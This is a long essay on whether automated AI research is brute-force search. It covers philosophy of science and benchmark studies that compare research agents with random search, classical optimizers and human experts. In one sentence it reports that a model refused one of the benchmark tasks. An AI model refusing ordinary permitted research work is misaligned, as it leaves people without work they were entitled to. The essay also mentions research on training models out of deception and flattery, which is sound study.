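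Thomas Kuhn's account of science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is harder to describe as a search, because he argued that a scientific revolution changes the standards for judging theories as well as the theories. In the seventeenth century, many natural philosophers expected a proper explanation to involve matter pushing on matter. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, so by that standard it was a step backwards. But it predicted the motions of the planets so well that later physicists dropped the standard. In a search, this would mean replacing the evaluator because of a candidate it should have rejected.

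But Kuhn thought that this was rare. Most scientists spend their whole careers on what he called normal science, solving puzzles under rules that the field already accepts. That resembles heuristic search even more closely than Popper's bold guessing does. Autoresearch can't produce a revolution because the agent isn't allowed to change the file that computes the score, and a human who obeyed the same rule couldn't produce one either. A system with permission to revise its own score would need some way to tell a better score from an easier one. Kuhn's scientists have no formula for that. They weigh accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and reasonable people weigh them differently. This is a difficulty for automation, but people manage without a formula, so the lack of one doesn't prove that machines can't do the same.

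Paul Feyerabend went further in *Against Method* (1975), where he claimed that for every rule of scientific method, there are cases where breaking it led to progress. His chief example is Galileo. In Galileo's day there was good evidence that the earth stands still. A stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot, when a moving earth should have left it behind. Telescope evidence about the sky was doubtful, because the telescope worked well on distant buildings but often showed double images of the stars. Galileo defended Copernicus anyway, and developed a new account of motion to explain why the stone would land at the foot of the tower even if the earth moved.

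Feyerabend claims that no rule of method works everywhere in science, but his evidence comes from a few dramatic episodes. If science has no fixed method, nobody can disqualify a research agent for failing to follow one. His claim is also close to what Wolpert and Macready proved about search, so it hardly counts against calling science a search.

The philosopher Buccella (2026), in *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, raises a different objection, that science is a social practice. Besides recording facts, scientists argue over interpretations and build shared standards over generations, and the authority of science rests on those human commitments. Buccella adds that AI models work only with the world as people have prepared it for them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended on a large database of structures that scientists had already worked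 out. On this view, full automation would produce a "caricature" of science.

Unlike Kuhn's revolutions, the social side of science is involved in every published result. Buccella's example of the double helix is weak, however. She describes it as a hypothesis that rested on expert reasoning, with no test available at the time. But James Watson and Francis Crick built their 1953 model with the help of X-ray measurements of DNA, which any rival model also had to fit.

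The point about prepared data fits AlphaFold better than a research agent, which runs experiments and gets results that weren't in any database. The agent still works inside a setup that people built, as BACON did. As for the claim about authority, if "science" means something that a human community does, then by definition no machine can do it alone. That doesn't settle whether an agent's findings are true or whether human reviewers would accept them. Disagreement among scientists may also make the search better, since a field whose members back different theories is less likely to be wrong all at once. A thousand copies of one language model would not have that protection unless somebody arranged for them to pursue different theories.

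### When random experiments beat theory

All these writers, even Feyerabend, assumed that a good theory helps a scientist choose experiments. Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman tested that assumption with a simulation in *Against Theory-Motivated Experimentation* (2026), which the Santa Fe Institute describes in *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026). Each simulated world was a set of clusters in a space of several dimensions. The institute compares it to an alien species whose members differ in traits such as height, weight and brain size. The simulated scientists were small neural networks that learned to compress and reconstruct their observations. They made observations, revised their theories, and shared data and theories with one another. Some chose observations to confirm a theory, some to falsify one, some to settle a disagreement between two theories, and others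 at random.

The simulated scientists who chose experiments at random developed the best theories of their world as a whole. Those who let theory guide them seemed to be doing well, because their theories fitted the data they had collected. But that data covered a narrower range, so it seldom included anything their theories couldn't explain. Real scientists can't compare a theory with the whole truth, so they would have no way to notice if they had the same problem.

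Measured in bits, the guidance from their theories was negative. Some evidence outside the simulation supports this. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on automated experiments in cognitive science, notes that biologists mutate genes at random and drug researchers screen compounds at random when they have no good model. It also cites work by Musslick and colleagues on active learning, in which a program picks the experiments that should be most informative according to its current model. When the model was the wrong type, the program sampled too narrowly and unbiased experiments did better.

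Many scientists have the opposite worry. The Transmitter's *Breaking the barrier between theorists and experimentalists* argues that neuroscience students learn to put experiments first, which leads to "random walk science". *Should theories have a control group* suggests a way to test who is right in a given field. If a theory is a tool for limiting the search space, researchers can compare it with random choice, the same blind baseline now applied to people.

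The simulation can't settle the question for science in general. Its worlds contained clusters but no mechanisms, so its simulated scientists couldn't derive a surprising prediction from a theory, as Einstein did. "Falsification" meant taking more observations near points that a theory had fitted badly, which is much weaker than what Popper had in mind.

The main limit is that somebody had fixed the space of possible experiments beforehand. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that all their strategies, including random choice, need this. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) translates their setup into research on charts. Its "theory-less" researcher picks at random which kinds of chart to compare, which judgment to ask of the viewer, and which data to plot, but already knows that the type of chart matters and that some data don't suit some charts. Like any brute-force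 search, random choice also needs the space to be small.

One famous case of drug discovery was close to brute-force search. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk, at the German company Bayer, tested one compound after another on infected mice until a red dye, Prontosil, cured them. It became the first widely used antibacterial drug. Bayer's chemists had narrowed the search by making dyes, partly because some dyes stain bacteria and so might also attack them. In 1935 researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris found that the body breaks Prontosil apart and that the colorless piece fights the infection, so the theory had led Bayer to an effective drug for the wrong reason.

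## Comparing an agent with blind and classical search on the same budget

Random choice is also a useful baseline for a research agent, provided that only the proposer differs and the problem, budget and evaluator stay the same. One lucky run can reverse the ranking, so the tester repeats every search with several random seeds and checks whether the difference between two proposers is larger than the spread between repeats.

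The budget can also be set in money, which matters because a language model costs far more per suggestion than a random-number generator. Another option is to keep the language model fixed and vary the strategy around it. *FML-bench* (2026) does this with six agents, including autoresearch and The AI Scientist. All six run on GPT-5.4 and get 100 steps on each of 18 tasks.

Classical optimizers are harder to beat than random search because they use earlier results to choose what to try next, even though they use no knowledge of the subject. If an agent beats random search but loses to a classical optimizer, its search is guided, though a much cheaper tool would have done better.

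### Nine methods on Karpathy's training script

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on autoresearch in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They tested four classical methods, four that rely on a language model, and one hybrid. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, split into five-minute runs, and was tested with three seeds. All started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991 bits per byte. A script picked 14 hyperparameters by collecting the constants in `train.py` whose names are in capitals, so nobody could keep only the promising ones, though people did set the range of each.

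The two most important classical methods are TPE and CMA-ES. TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) sorts past trials into a good group and the rest, then proposes values that are common in the good group and rare outside it. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud around its current best guess. As results come in, it moves the center toward the better candidates and stretches or tilts the cloud along directions that have produced better results. It can learn, for example, that a deeper model needs a smaller batch, without any information about what a layer or a batch is.

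Among the language-model methods, the "fixed-space agent" saw earlier results and suggested values for the 14 settings. The "code-editing agent" could rewrite `train.py` freely, as in autoresearch. The other two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict how well candidates will score. Most of these runs used Qwen 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The code-editing agent and the hybrid also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the strongest models available.

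| Method | Mean best score (lower is better) | Spread between seeds | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur hybrid, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC (another classical method) | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
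| LLAMBO, original design, Qwen 27B | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version, Qwen 27B | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Fixed-space agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

With Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent improved on the starting score almost four times as much as random search did, so it was not searching blindly. But it did no better than TPE, a classical search method from 2011. Their scores differed by 0.0002, about a tenth of the spread between seeds.

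The code-editing agent also had a much larger search space than TPE, and the study had no baseline of random code edits. Results with weaker models suggest how hard that space is to search. When the agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, about nine in ten of its trials failed, mostly because the edited script crashed. With a Qwen model of only 0.8 billion weights, the agent ended at its starting value of 0.9910.

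The guidance in these searches is hard to measure in bits. Random search made about 1,700 draws over its three runs and never reached TPE's average score of 0.9768, so the chance of a random trial reaching it is below about 1 in 570, with 95% confidence. TPE reached that score in roughly 320 trials, so its guidance was probably at least 0.8 bits and may have been far higher. Only a much larger random baseline could narrow the estimate.

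### What the memory failures say about learning

Some settings make the model too big for the GPU's memory, which crashes the run. More than half of the random trials crashed this way. TPE and CMA-ES crashed much less often because they learned which regions to avoid. LLAMBO's original design listed every crash in the prompt, yet 48% of its trials still crashed, which suggests that Qwen 27B made little use of the record. Ferreira and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the later version, which crashed in 61% of trials, but that version hid failed trials from the model's predictions, so it is weaker evidence.

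A low crash rate doesn't prove that a model keeps track of its results well. The fixed-space agent rarely crashed because its steps between trials were small, on average about 1/24 the size of random search's, and it ended close to where it began. In code editing, the crash rate fell from 19% with the smallest Qwen model to 5% with Opus 4.6. A stronger model may learn more from earlier crashes, or it may be able to predict how much memory a change will need without them. Running the models with the history hidden would distinguish these explanations.

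Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding crashes mattered more than trying a wide variety of settings. But a crash takes less than 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 full runs per seed, compared with about 280 for TPE. Lost time can explain only a little of random search's poor score. Most of the runs it completed used badly chosen settings.

### Centaur and the later runs

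The hybrid, Centaur, runs the search with CMA-ES and consults the language model on 30% of trials. In those trials, the model receives the candidate that CMA-ES proposes, the center, width and shape of the distribution CMA-ES samples from, the five best settings so far and the last 20 trials. The model can replace the candidate and nearly always does. CMA-ES then learns from the result, whether or not the candidate was its own.

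In one trial, CMA-ES suggested batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit a GPU, and switched every layer to short-range attention, which saves memory. The revised configuration achieved a new best score. CMA-ES would have had to find such changes by trial and error.

Even so, the model's suggestions weren't better on average. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined most closely, the model made 32% of the proposals and found 25% of the improvements. It may have helped by moving CMA-ES's search to places it would not have reached alone. When Qwen 27B made 80% of the proposals, the score worsened to 0.9902, which was worse than random search.

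The original comparison used only three seeds. Ferreira and colleagues later added more, along with newer models, and the ranking changed. TPE's average moved to 0.9755, and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 averaged 0.9753. The fixed-space agent, which did poorly with Qwen 27B, reached 0.9757 with Opus 4.6 and 0.9752 with Opus 4.7. These scores are all tied, so the original conclusion that classical methods beat language-model agents in a fixed space held for a mid-sized open model but not for the strongest models. Centaur still led with Opus 4.6, though its lead narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, it did no better than TPE.

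Unlike many research agents, these agents could not search the literature or use other tools. The result also covers only one small training script, a task well suited to classical tuners. On that task, a strong language model with extensive prior knowledge of training neural networks matched the score of TPE, a 2011 algorithm that learned what it needed from about 300 results.

### Evolutionary search against plain sampling

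Another way to test a research agent is to keep its language model and remove the search machinery around it. AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative, have a lot of this machinery. They choose some earlier programs as parents for the language model to rewrite, favoring a mix of high scores and variety.

*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system. When the system refines good programs, it picks parents with a probability proportional to one over their rank, so the best program is twice as likely to be picked as the second best. To stop an early leader from taking over the whole search, it also keeps several separate populations, called islands, and occasionally copies good programs between them.

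*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then shows the model three of those that ran, along with their scores, and asks for 20 more. It picks the three at random, regardless of score, and starts over after ten generations.

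The test used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each method had $20 per problem, the same family of Gemini models and the same prompt with few hints. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both took one to three hours per problem instead of about ten, because they can test many programs at once.

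Gideoni and colleagues call the first method "random sampling", but the samples come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model trained on a vast amount of code and mathematics. They are very different from random strings of characters or random changes to a working program. Each sample draws on the model's prior knowledge but not on the results of earlier samples. The method is a control for what evolution adds, so its success is evidence against the value of the evolutionary machinery, not the value of the language model.

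The scores of four and six out of nine are tentative, because ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem and two of the results in each count were ties. They show that the extra machinery had no clear advantage, but not that sampling is better. All three methods did badly on one problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. Both samplers found arrangements of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402. AlphaEvolve had reached 593, one more than the earlier record, with a budget that DeepMind has not disclosed and probably more expert help.

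In machine learning competitions, independent sampling matched or beat the specialized agent AIDE on only two of ten tasks, while sequential sampling did so on six. Seeing earlier programs seems to help when the first attempt is rarely good enough. For these tasks, both samplers needed an extra step in which the model read error messages and fixed its code, because first attempts hardly ever ran.

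Assumpção and colleagues report contrary evidence, though they were testing their own system. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller open model, their full evolutionary system beat repeated prompting on every benchmark they tried. It was also the only version to beat AlphaEvolve's reported result for packing 32 circles. Evolutionary systems also differed from one another. With the same model and budget, CODEEVOLVE averaged 2.636 over three runs for 26 circles, while ShinkaEvolve averaged 2.476. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. If a strong model can write a near-record program directly, selection can add little, but a weaker model may need many small steps to get there.

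### Changing the problem instead of the search

On several problems, all the methods stopped at almost the same score. Gideoni and colleagues suspected that the way people had set up the problems was limiting the scores, and tested this on the uncertainty inequality. This problem concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mix of waves. Both have a distance from zero beyond which they are never negative. The product of these two distances can't fall below some unknown constant, so every example function gives an upper bound on that constant. The aim is to find a function that gives the lowest bound.

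The usual formulation builds the function from four standard pieces and searches for the best weights. With it, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the pieces to avoid numerical errors and allowed eight of them. ShinkaEvolve and both samplers all reached 0.3482 with this new formulation, again for $20 each. This change, which people made, lowered the bound about 20 times as much as searching within the old formulation had.

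The prompt also affects the results. ShinkaEvolve comes with a circle-packing prompt that includes the best known result and hints such as putting larger circles near the center. It found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both samplers slightly worse, perhaps because they were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. Comparing systems that each use their own prompt therefore partly measures the prompt writers' contribution.

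### Noisy scores reward luck

The mathematical problems have exact scores, but many evaluators are noisy. Gideoni and colleagues also used independent sampling, ShinkaEvolve and an older system called ADAS to design "scaffolds" for answering questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A scaffold is a fixed sequence of calls to a language model. Each search tested its scaffolds three times on the 30 questions of the 2024 contest and kept the one with the highest score.

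The winners' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on the 2025 questions. A simple hand-designed scaffold, which takes the most common of several answers from the model, lost only about five points and did better than all the automated designs. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the winners ten times on the 2024 questions, their scores dropped there too, which showed that part of their advantage had been luck.

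Gideoni and colleagues calculate that measuring a score to within half a point (one standard deviation) takes about 60 repeats of the contest. With three repeats, the error would therefore be about 2.2 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about five points better than it is. Testing more scaffolds makes this worse, because an unusually lucky score becomes more likely. They propose giving every candidate a small initial test and retesting only the best 20% or so. With this change and a better way of comparing noisy scores, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a ten-way vote.

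### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam video

Li set out to show that agents search for new architectures and don't just tune hyperparameters. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments on collision detection in 27 days. After 50 trials, the agents' best design scored 0.985 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.965 for random search. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, and hyperparameters explained the other 6%.

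The agents and random search did not have the same budget at 50 trials, however. Li counted the agents' trials from the point when the last of several bugs had been fixed, and by then the agents had already run about 7,500 experiments, whose results were flawed but still informative. Random search started with no earlier results and had only 172 runs in total. By 100 trials, random search had risen to 0.975 while the agents had not improved, which halved the gap.

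The 94% is not evidence of discovery, because if one backbone is much better than the others, architecture will explain most of the variation no matter who picks the experiments. In Li's data on a second set of collision videos, architecture explained 75% of the variation across 31 runs, all chosen by random search. Random search also found the winning backbone on the first dataset. The 94% also depends on how many experiments each architecture received, and it falls to 50% when each has ten.

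Another reason for caution is that Li, the sole author, tested Li's own software. The scores are also inconsistent, since the best design in the list of results scores 0.9245 while the comparison with random search includes scores above 0.98. For much of the campaign, bugs made the system ignore some of the agents' choices, including the loss function they had asked for, so the agents drew lessons from settings that had no effect. People had to find the bugs. These problems make the study weak evidence about how well agents guide a large program of experiments, though it is still good evidence that they can keep one going.

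### Where the guidance came from

The three studies suggest that these agents are probably not doing pure brute-force search. Most of the visible guidance came from the language model's training and from people's choices of search space, prompt and score. Learning from the results contributed less, or was at least less visible. For example, ShinkaEvolve gained little from selecting its better programs, and Qwen 27B kept running out of memory.

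In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu tested learning more directly by giving agents false results, made by shuffling the true outcomes among the experiments. The agents, which ran on open models, had to choose genes to alter and molecules to test. They did just as well with the false results as with the true ones, so they could not have been learning anything useful from the results. Classical methods consistently beat the agents.

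Newer models do seem to use feedback. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents five attempts to improve the hyperparameters in each of 30 research projects. On a scale where 0 matches the starting settings and 1 the published result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 0.31, while random search and TPE both scored slightly below zero. Hiding the intermediate results made the agents perform worse.

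But TPE can learn almost nothing from five trials, and the benchmark scores the last attempt, not the best one. An agent can return to its best settings for the last attempt, while random search just makes another random draw. The gap may therefore overstate how much better the agents search.

A good starting point can also be mistaken for skill at searching. *Using Large Language Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* reported early on that language models improve the first phase of a search. For models trained on tabular data, *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) traces this head start to the default settings that the search began with. Given the same defaults, classical search caught up within a few trials and then did better. The language model's own proposals brought no measurable gain on held-out data. Ferreira and colleagues had avoided this problem by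 starting every method from Karpathy's settings.

If language models supply knowledge and classical optimizers keep better track of results, combining them is an obvious next step. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) follows the idea behind Centaur by giving an agent a statistical model of the results so far that it can use in each decision.

All these comparisons used language models weaker than those now available. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, but did not compare them with random or classical search. Each agent had four hours to improve the training algorithm in a research project. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted things like hyperparameters and the length of training, while the other 122 changed how the model learns. Those 122 scored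 higher on average, at 0.226 against 0.126, on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.

The agents tuned less when they reasoned more. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 64% at the highest.

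## Comparing an agent with human experts on the same budget

An agent can beat random search and still be a poor researcher. Testers therefore compare agents with human experts by giving both the same task and the same budget. Who wins often depends on the unit they use to measure the budget.

Suppose a person and an agent reach the same score on a task. The person takes five days, runs 30 experiments that use 20 GPU hours in total, and costs $6,000. The agent takes one day, runs 300 experiments that use 100 GPU hours in total, spread over several machines, and costs $1,000. In this invented case, the person needed a tenth as many experiments and a fifth as many GPU hours, while the agent took a fifth of the time and cost a sixth as much.

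Critics who call automated research brute force object to wasted experiments and computing time, but a company deciding who should do the work may care more about how many days it takes and how much it costs. The agent in this example would be the better choice by those measures, though the criticism about waste would still be fair.

### Many cheap attempts against a few expensive ones

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares Claude agents with human researchers on the task of training a strong language model using only a much weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it performs as well as it could. Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about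 $18,000.

The agents did better when time is measured in calendar days, but they worked a combined 800 hours, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would work 112. Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, which is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. Agents that run many cheap experiments could "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached directly.

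People also supplied some of the guidance by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached less than three times the human score. The best method depended partly on the setup in which the agents had found it. It scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding, but produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

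*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared agents with a larger group of people. The task was to train small models out of faults such as deception and flattery. Twenty-eight researchers, each with a published paper on at least one of these faults, had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven faults. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to two days and typically tried about 150 methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPU, and a researcher cost $150 an hour.

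The researchers never saw how their ideas scored, so they could not improve them, whereas the agents saw every result. The agents also entered far more methods. Even if each agent method had been no more promising than a human idea, the agents would have had about a three in four chance of winning all seven contests. For both reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

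They also gave the human ideas to a new set of agents as starting points. Thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All the runs began with the same review of published work, so even the agents that chose their own direction had a good deal of human guidance.

### Where people overtake agents

In 2024, METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning engineering problems. Agents did better than human experts when both had two hours, but the experts did better with longer budgets. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents of 2024 and 2025 in general.

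Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it fills its basket quickly and then stalls, while a person with a ladder keeps picking. A second robot of the same kind adds little, because the first has already taken the low apples. So an agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 won't necessarily do so on $2,000.

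METR (2026) has since turned the crossing point into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that amount, and the person is better value above it. Cunningham and colleagues at METR estimated the horizon for the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest from which Karpathy's agent got some of its ideas.

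METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled how long they had spent on six of their improvements. Most of that time had gone into ideas that failed. From these interviews and a language model's figures for other contributions, METR estimated that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, at a cost of about $2,500.

METR then let six language models work on a record from March 2026, with 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the final programs again. GPT-5.5 produced a real speed-up of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, with expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300 respectively. At METR's price for human work, $10,000 would have bought a speed-up of about 4%.

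These horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. If human work to achieve a 1% speed-up costs $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. Earlier agents had also contributed to the starting record, so some of the easiest improvements may already have been made. The Decoder points out that METR left out several newer models, including Opus 5.

The agents' work on this task was partly brute-force search. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely rearrangements of a few settings. The human contributors used little computing power, and one of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The maintainer of the speedrun described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he liked a few of them. He would have accepted changes that accounted for about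 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

### Separating judgment from programming

In all these contests, an agent could win by writing code faster or making fewer programming mistakes, without choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) removed this advantage by giving every contestant the same programmer.

The contestant, called the Researcher, is either a person or a language model, and describes an experiment in words. A separate agent called the Coder, which always runs on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The Coder is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. One monitoring program rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Another rejects reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to try next.

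Each run has one Nvidia H100 GPU and ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The Researcher can spend any amount of that time thinking, but can run only one experiment at a time. It sees a validation score after each submission, but the final result comes from held-out data.

The test has eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and modeling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but they published one task that they had left out of the test. In that task, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about five billion tokens of raw web text to train a small model in nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, but each language counts equally in the score, so the Researcher has to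 decide how much of the Chinese to discard and how often to repeat the Zulu.

Twenty-four experts took part, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn compared this baseline with 20 language models, which made six attempts at each task.

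### The compute multiplier

The main result is a compute multiplier, the computing time an expert needs to reach a score divided by the time the agent needs. If the expert reaches a final score after 40 hours and the agent reaches the same score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the agent ends with a lower score than the expert, the comparison uses the agent's final score instead. If the agent took 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after ten, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

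Jaffe and Sherburn use geometric means to average the multipliers over runs and tasks. Models far above or below the experts' level are hard to compare with the experts directly, so they first compare each of these models with one closer to its own level. The table also gives the final score on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
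|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Opus 5.0, maximum effort | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 (0.00–0.04) | 0.11 | 403 |

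A multiplier of 2.30 means that Opus 5.5 needed about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the best experts got in 40. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed its result. The intervals for Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 all include 1, so those models may be no better than the experts.

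Measured in computing time, Opus 5.5 had about 1.2 bits more guidance than the best expert. TasteVal has no blind baseline, so it can't show either one's total. The number of attempts did not decide the ranking. GPT-3.5 proposed 403 experiments per run, far more than any other contestant, and ranked at the bottom with Llama 3.1. The monitor rejected more than half of those proposals, and the rejected ones used no computing time.

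Opus 5.5 also cost less, averaging $282 per run compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPU time accounts for about $100 of each figure. The median model run lasted 48 hours, while the median expert worked 67 hours.

The comparison by number of experiments is less clear. Opus 5.5 proposed half as many as the best experts, but models may have included more in each one. Fable 5.1, for example, often bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

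Unlike the agents on RE-Bench, Opus 5.5 kept its lead over people as the budget grew. Its multiplier stays between 2.0 and 2.4 for any cutoff from 10 to 40 hours. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against money, it scored higher than the experts at lower cost, so it has no expenditure horizon within those budgets. One might still appear in longer runs.

### Why speed and final scores grow at different rates

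The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

Both trends can hold because results improve quickly at the start of a run and slowly later. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 0.15 to the score, and the expert finishes at 1 after 40 hours. An agent with a multiplier of 2 reaches 1 after 20 hours, has time for one more doubling, and finishes at 1.15. An agent with a multiplier of 4 reaches 1 after 10 hours, has time for two more doublings, and finishes at 1.30. The second agent is twice as efficient as the first, but its final score is only 13% higher.

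The real figures are similar. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, or three doublings, and the final score rose from 0.70 to 1.14.

Agents have been reaching a given result twice as fast every three months, which matters a great deal to a laboratory that is short of GPUs. But their best results have improved much more slowly, so it would be misleading to say that they become twice as good at research every three months. The three-month figure, which Jaffe and Sherburn also use in two forecasts of AI progress, is based on less than a year of models. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's multiplier.

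### More thought, not more trials

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether longer thinking helps by running Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its multiplier rose from 0.58 at low effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum, while the number of experiments per run hardly changed (19, 25 and 22). The gain must have come mostly from better experiments or better use of their results, which is hard to reconcile with brute-force search.

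In a further version, Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. This made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as at maximum effort, but the 95% interval is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. In these runs the model read more widely and often wrote down the number it expected from an experiment and the conditions for stopping it early.

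More trials did not help Opus 4.8. When it wrote its own code instead of working through the Coder, it did about three times as many training runs in the same computing time, but its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 under the usual arrangement, a difference well within the noise. This also suggests that splitting the work with the Coder had not held the models back.

An agent that could predict results perfectly would hardly need to run experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the contest, given a description of each and the earlier results from the same run. They measured the errors relative to the usual change from one score to the next. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation in training and scoring makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. Models have closed about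 half of the gap between these two figures, so they can partly predict results but still have to run the experiments.

The human experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The same weakness explains why Karpathy's chart of improvements includes a change of seed, and why the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 in METR's test vanished.

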